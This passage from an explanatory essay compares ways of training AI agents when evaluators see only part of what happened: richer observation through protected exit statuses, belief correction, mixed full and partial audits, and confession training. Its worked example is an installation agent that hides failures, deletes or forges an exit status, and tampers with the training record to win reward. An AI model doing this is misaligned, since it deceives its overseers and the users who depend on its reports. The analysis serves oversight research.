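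The result is a theorem about idealised debaters, and nobody has yet shown that language models trained under these rules would behave this way. The theorem also assumes that the judge answers the small final questions correctly.

### Persuading the verifier

Any method that rewards critiques redirects some of the incentive to manage appearances towards misleading the verifier. The monitor can gain by persuading the verifier of faults that don't exist, and the agent can gain from deceptions that the verifier wouldn't believe if the monitor reported them. The incentive shrinks if accusations are easier to judge than the agent's work, because a verifier that makes fewer mistakes leaves less to exploit. If accusations are just as hard to judge, critique only changes who has to be fooled. The results of Li and colleagues are reasonable evidence that the incentive can shrink in tasks where the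 record contains both the offence and the rule, but not in tasks where the verifier has to rely on the agent's expertise, which the results don't address.

People have trouble in that situation. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two studies with questions about law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban, subjects most participants knew little about. Each question had two possible answers. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI system answered 75% of them correctly, and participants in the second study knew only that the system was right most of the time.

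In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions before and after talking to a language model. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have reached the model's 75% by always accepting its answers.

The second study gave participants much more opportunity to check. Its 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks, spending about 20 minutes on web research for each. The AI system also gave half of them a list of questions meant to help them test its answer.

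| Group | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI answer and web research | 74% |
| AI answer, AI research guidance and web research | 73% |
| Web research only (10 people) | 73% |

The guidance didn't help. Participants became more confident in the AI system's answer after their research, even when it was wrong, and a $15 bonus for each correct answer in the later part of the study didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people counted every claim they could confirm as support for the final answer. Two of the ten people in the group without AI help scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study, but the group was too small to show that the help did harm.

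These results are discouraging, but they aren't a test of critique. The guidance contained no criticism of the answer, and experts thought only about 40% of its questions were likely to be useful. The models are also several generations old. A better critic would point out a specific fault, as CriticGPT did, leaving the evaluator with less to work out.

In the first study, half of the participants read AI-written arguments for both answers before talking to the model. This didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall, but they did better than the other half on the questions the model had got wrong, which are the ones where an evaluator needs a critic. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. Still, it suggests that an evaluator inclined to trust an AI system benefits more from a direct argument against its answer than from advice on how to check it.

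## Richer observation and belief correction compared on the same cases

Richer observation is meant to give the evaluator a truer picture of what happened. Belief correction, an alternative that Lang and colleagues also explore, leaves that picture unchanged and changes how the training program interprets the evaluator's judgments. The program treats each judgment as being about what the evaluator believed had happened, and infers the evaluator's values from that. This can fail even with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs, because some differences in value never affect any judgment, so the evaluator's values remain ambiguous.

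### Five versions of the installation task

In one simulation of the CUDA task, Lang and colleagues gave the installation a 50% chance of success, set the extra penalty for a hidden failure at 1, and had the evaluator assign a 50% probability to a hidden failure when the log showed nothing.

Their example has no exit status, so the comparison below adds one. An exit status is a number that a command returns when it ends, normally zero for success and non-zero for failure. Discarding the error messages doesn't change it. A hidden failure therefore still leaves a non-zero status, while an agent that stops after installing the drivers leaves no status for CUDA.

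| | Install, log errors | Install, hide failures | Stop after drivers | Training selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | |
| Original log, standard learning | 3.5 | 4.5 | −2.0 | Hide failures |
| Protected exit status, standard learning | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | Log errors |
| Original log, belief correction | Not fixed | Not fixed | Not fixed | Undetermined; hid failures in simulation |
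| Protected exit status, belief correction | Not fixed | Not fixed | 1.0 | Undetermined |
| Alterable exit status, standard learning | 3.5 | 6.0 | 1.0 | Hide failures and delete the status |

With the original log, a hidden failure looks worth −2, halfway between the value of a harmless stop (1) and the failure's true value (−5). A reported failure looks worth −4.

An exit status that the agent can't alter removes the confusion. The evaluator now values a hidden failure at −5, and training selects normal logging. With these values, training selects normal logging even if the evaluator isn't certain, as long as a non-zero status raises its suspicion of a hidden failure from 50% to more than 5/6.

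Belief correction does worse here. Even with exact information about the evaluator's beliefs, the program in Lang and colleagues' simulation selected hiding in all ten training runs. The evaluator's choices reveal the average value of a silent log, but not the separate values of stopping and a hidden failure. An evaluator who valued stopping at −1 and a hidden failure at −3 would also value a silent log at −2. With matching changes for runs in which the agent never installs the drivers, this evaluator would make exactly the same choices. A program that learned these values would score hiding at 4.0 and normal logging at 3.5.

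Lang and colleagues point to a similar ambiguity in the successful runs. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the evaluator's choices show only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the evaluator thinks both kinds are equally likely, values of 12 for a success with suppression and 10 for one without it would fit the choices as well as the true values of 11 and 11.

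This second gap remains when the developer combines belief correction with the exit status, because both kinds of success return zero. If the program settles on 12 and 10, it scores hiding at 3.5 and normal logging at 3.0, so it again selects hiding. Standard learning with the same exit status avoids this mistake because it gives the same score to successes that look the same. Equal scores happen to be correct in this example, so adding belief correction can make the result worse. Listing every command in the log would close the gap, but the evaluator would then see everything that matters and have no beliefs left to correct.

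In the last version, the agent can delete the exit status, and the evaluator trusts the record. A hidden failure with no status looks the same as a harmless stop, so it earns 1. Hiding now has an apparent return of 6.0, compared with 4.5 before the developer added anything, because the new channel leads the evaluator to stop treating a silent log as suspicious. Training selects hiding as long as deleting the status lowers the agent's return by less than 2.5. If the agent can instead write a false zero that the evaluator accepts as proof, every run looks worth 11, including runs in which the agent never tried to install CUDA.

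### Where belief correction does better

The comparison is less one-sided in the other cases that Lang and colleagues simulated. When the installation has a 10% chance of success and the evaluator is 90% suspicious of a silent log, the agent should stop after the drivers. With a protected exit status, standard learning selects stopping, because stopping appears to be worth 1 and both ways of installing appear to be worth less than 0. Belief correction with the original log also selected stopping, but the ambiguity remained, and Lang and colleagues attributed the result to luck.

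In the NumPy task, where standard learning never makes the right choice, belief correction succeeds because the choices determine every value up to an added constant once the evaluator's beliefs are known. The program then selects the quiet installation whether or not the evaluator trusts the agent. An exit status would also work, but someone would have to look at it, while belief correction gives the evaluator nothing extra to read.

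The evaluator in the NumPy task still misjudges the agent after belief correction. If the evaluator gives a quiet success only a 10% probability, they underrate the selected policy by 2.25. This error no longer affects training, but the evaluator may still act on it, for instance by reinstalling NumPy or giving the next job to someone else. Richer observation also helps people decide what to do with the agent's work.

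### What each remedy has to get right

The exit status works only if it is accurate, it covers every installation attempt, and someone reads it. If the agent can start the installer through a process whose status nobody records, a failed installation again looks like stopping.

Belief correction needs an accurate account of what the evaluator concluded, which depends on what the evaluator read. Suppose a developer adds the exit status to the log and assumes that evaluators use it, but they ignore it and still value a hidden failure at −2. The program treats that value as if it came from evaluators who knew about the failure, so it scores hiding at 4.5, the same score that standard learning gave with the original log.

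Li and colleagues object that belief correction requires developers to specify the evaluator's possible beliefs by hand, which doesn't carry over to open-ended work in ordinary language. The objection is strong against the version Lang and colleagues simulated, where a belief covers whole histories of the computer. Lang and Forré weaken the requirement by allowing a more flexible model, provided it can represent everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from existing large AI models, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

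| | Richer observation | Belief correction |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Truthful and complete channels that evaluators read | A correct model of evaluators' beliefs, and a reliable record for the training program |
| Remaining failures | Tampering, unrecorded outcomes, inattention | Ambiguity, a wrong belief model, tampering with the program's record |
| Main cost | Protecting channels, and evaluators' time | Studying evaluators' beliefs, again whenever their view changes |
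| Evidence | Experiments with AI agents and field studies of people, with mixed results | Theorems and simulations of very small tasks |

The evidence favours richer observation, though partly because researchers have tried it far more often. Nobody has shown that belief correction fails at scale.

### The record that the training program needs

Belief correction gives the training program the evaluator's values, but to apply them to new behaviour, the program also needs information about what the agent actually did.

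Lang and Forré illustrate the idea with the robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball. If the evaluator approved because she believed the hand had grasped the ball, the program should infer that she values grasping, and reward grasping from then on. To do so, it must distinguish a hand around the ball from a hand in front of it. This is simple in a simulation, because the simulator stores the exact position of every object. A program that had only the evaluator's video could not tell the two apart any better than she could.

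Lang and colleagues' set-up confirms this. The program infers a reward for each state, including separate rewards for a hidden failure and for stopping, and it has access to the full sequence of states behind each log. Suppose it correctly infers that a hidden failure is worth −5. When a new run produces a silent log, the program can subtract the right amount only if another record shows whether the installation failed. If it has only the log and uses the evaluator's 50% guess, the run scores −2, and hiding the failure is as advantageous as before.

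The problem returns in full if the agent can tamper with the program's record. If the agent can make a hidden failure register as a stop, the program awards 1 instead of −5, and hiding scores 6.0, the same as when the agent deletes an exit status that the evaluator trusts. Even a perfect model of the evaluator doesn't prevent this, because the forgery deceives the program, not the evaluator. Keeping the record from the evaluator does not protect it as holding out a sensor would, because the record is used to compute the reward.

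When a reliable record is easy for the evaluator to understand, as an exit status is, the developer should show it to them. But some reliable records are of little use to a person, such as ten thousand positions of a robot's joints or the full contents of a computer's memory. Belief correction makes most sense for these records, which software can use but the evaluator can't. A developer who has no reliable record would do better to put the effort into getting one.

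The program also needs information about what the evaluator saw. If software displayed the log, that software can save a copy. If the evaluator watched a physical scene, the program may have only probabilities for what she noticed. Lang and colleagues show that in that case her values can be recovered only under further conditions.

### Using both together

Adding the exit status didn't make belief correction work in the installation task, but it did reduce the ambiguity. With the original log, the evaluator's values can change in two independent ways without changing any choice. The exit status removes the first, which moves value between stopping and a hidden failure. A list of commands would remove the second, which moves value between the two kinds of success.

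A new channel can't increase the ambiguity for an evaluator who updates beliefs consistently. The evaluator's belief after seeing the old log is an average of the beliefs that the more detailed logs would have produced, so any difference in value that affected judgments before still affects them. The most useful channel therefore separates outcomes that the evaluator might value differently but can't yet tell apart, since another view of outcomes the evaluator can already tell apart adds nothing.

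But the new channel also changes what evaluators believe, which makes the old belief model wrong. Once evaluators read the exit status, they value a stop at 1 and a hidden failure at −5. In a program that still uses the old model, evaluators are modeled as giving a 50% probability to a hidden failure in both cases. The program then has two conflicting judgments for the same modeled belief and cannot determine which outcome the evaluator disliked. Developers should therefore add channels before they measure beliefs, and measure again after every change.

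### A few full evaluations among many partial ones

Developers can also show evaluators everything only some of the time. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing expensive evaluations that use full observations with cheap ones that use partial observations. They cite *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024), which studied how to divide a budget between accurate and inaccurate labels.

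The experiments used yes-or-no versions of standard language tests. A small language model supplied the cheap labels, which were often wrong, and the researchers assumed that an accurate label cost ten times as much. They trained a larger model on the cheap labels and then on the accurate ones. The table gives the best average accuracy on three of the tests, with the budget measured by the number of accurate labels it could buy.

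| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

When the budget is very small, cheap labels are the best choice because the model needs many examples. Once it has learned what it can from them, accurate labels help more. At a budget of 257, the best split is roughly half on each. Larger models seemed to need fewer accurate labels, although the comparison included a commercial model whose training the researchers couldn't fully control.

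These results are encouraging about cost but less informative about incentives, because the cheap labels came from a weak model's mistakes on fixed questions and no agent was learning to produce those mistakes. Mallen and Belrose also caution that they studied only classification and that their tests weren't reliable enough to measure accuracy above 99%. Rare hidden failures in that last 1% could matter a great deal.

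In the installation task, how the developer combines the evaluations matters more than the budget. Suppose a hidden failure receives −5 from evaluators with the full record and −2 from those with the original log, and training averages the two. The average falls below the −4 for a reported failure only if more than two thirds of the evaluations use the full record, so with only occasional audits, hiding a failure would still score better than reporting it. Training on the full evaluations last, as Mallen and Belrose did, might give them more influence, but nobody has tested this on an agent that gains from the errors of evaluators who see only the original log.

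Full evaluations are much more useful when the developer uses them to resolve ambiguity. In the idealised task, the developer could determine both of the values that belief correction could not by showing evaluators the complete records of one hidden failure and one success with suppressed errors, and comparing each with other runs often enough to measure its value. The program could then correctly interpret all the evaluations made without the full record. It would be wise to use separate groups for the two kinds of evaluation, because evaluators who discover hidden failures in the full records will probably become more suspicious of silent logs, and the belief model would then need updating.

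Choosing which runs to evaluate in full is difficult. Mallen and Belrose tried using the accurate labels on the examples where the partly trained model was least certain. At a budget of 257, accuracy was 79%, compared with 77% without this method, a difference close to the margin of error. The method could also miss runs with hidden failures, because if cheap evaluators consistently overrated those runs, the model would be confident and wrong about them. Developers would therefore also need to choose some runs for full evaluation at random.

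### Asking the system what happened

The agent usually has better access to its own actions than any evaluator does, so developers could ask it what it did. Lang and colleagues point out that this would bring training closer to full observation and might remove the need to model the evaluator's beliefs. But developers would then face the unsolved problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried a more direct approach in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. After the model gives its main answer, they ask it for a confession, which is a report on whether it followed its instructions in letter and spirit. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession does not affect the reward for the main answer. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 this way and tested it on invented facts, disobeyed instructions, scheming and cheating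 on tasks. The model often admitted to faults that its main answer had concealed, and training made its confessions modestly more honest.

Separating the two rewards is sensible because the model loses no task reward by admitting a fault. But it leaves the incentive to commit the fault unchanged. An installation agent trained this way would still get more task reward by hiding failures and, if the method worked, would then report that it had hidden them. The report would help a developer looking for problems and a user who needs to know whether CUDA works.

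If the developer deducts confessed faults from the task reward, the task reward for a hidden failure falls from −2 to −5 when the agent admits it. The agent then gains 3 by denying the failure, and the reward for honesty has to outweigh this gain even though a false denial may go unnoticed. A confession that affects the task reward is therefore another channel the agent controls.

Li and colleagues also note that confession depends on the model recognising its own faults. An agent that learned to discard error messages because this scored well might not consider it a fault, in which case its confession would be incomplete but sincere. Even when the agent recognises the fault, the grader needs independent evidence of what happened, or training will reward confessions that merely sound frank. For the installation agent, a protected exit status could provide that evidence. Developers could train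 confessions on installations where they have the status, then test them on other tasks whose outcomes they have checked by hand.
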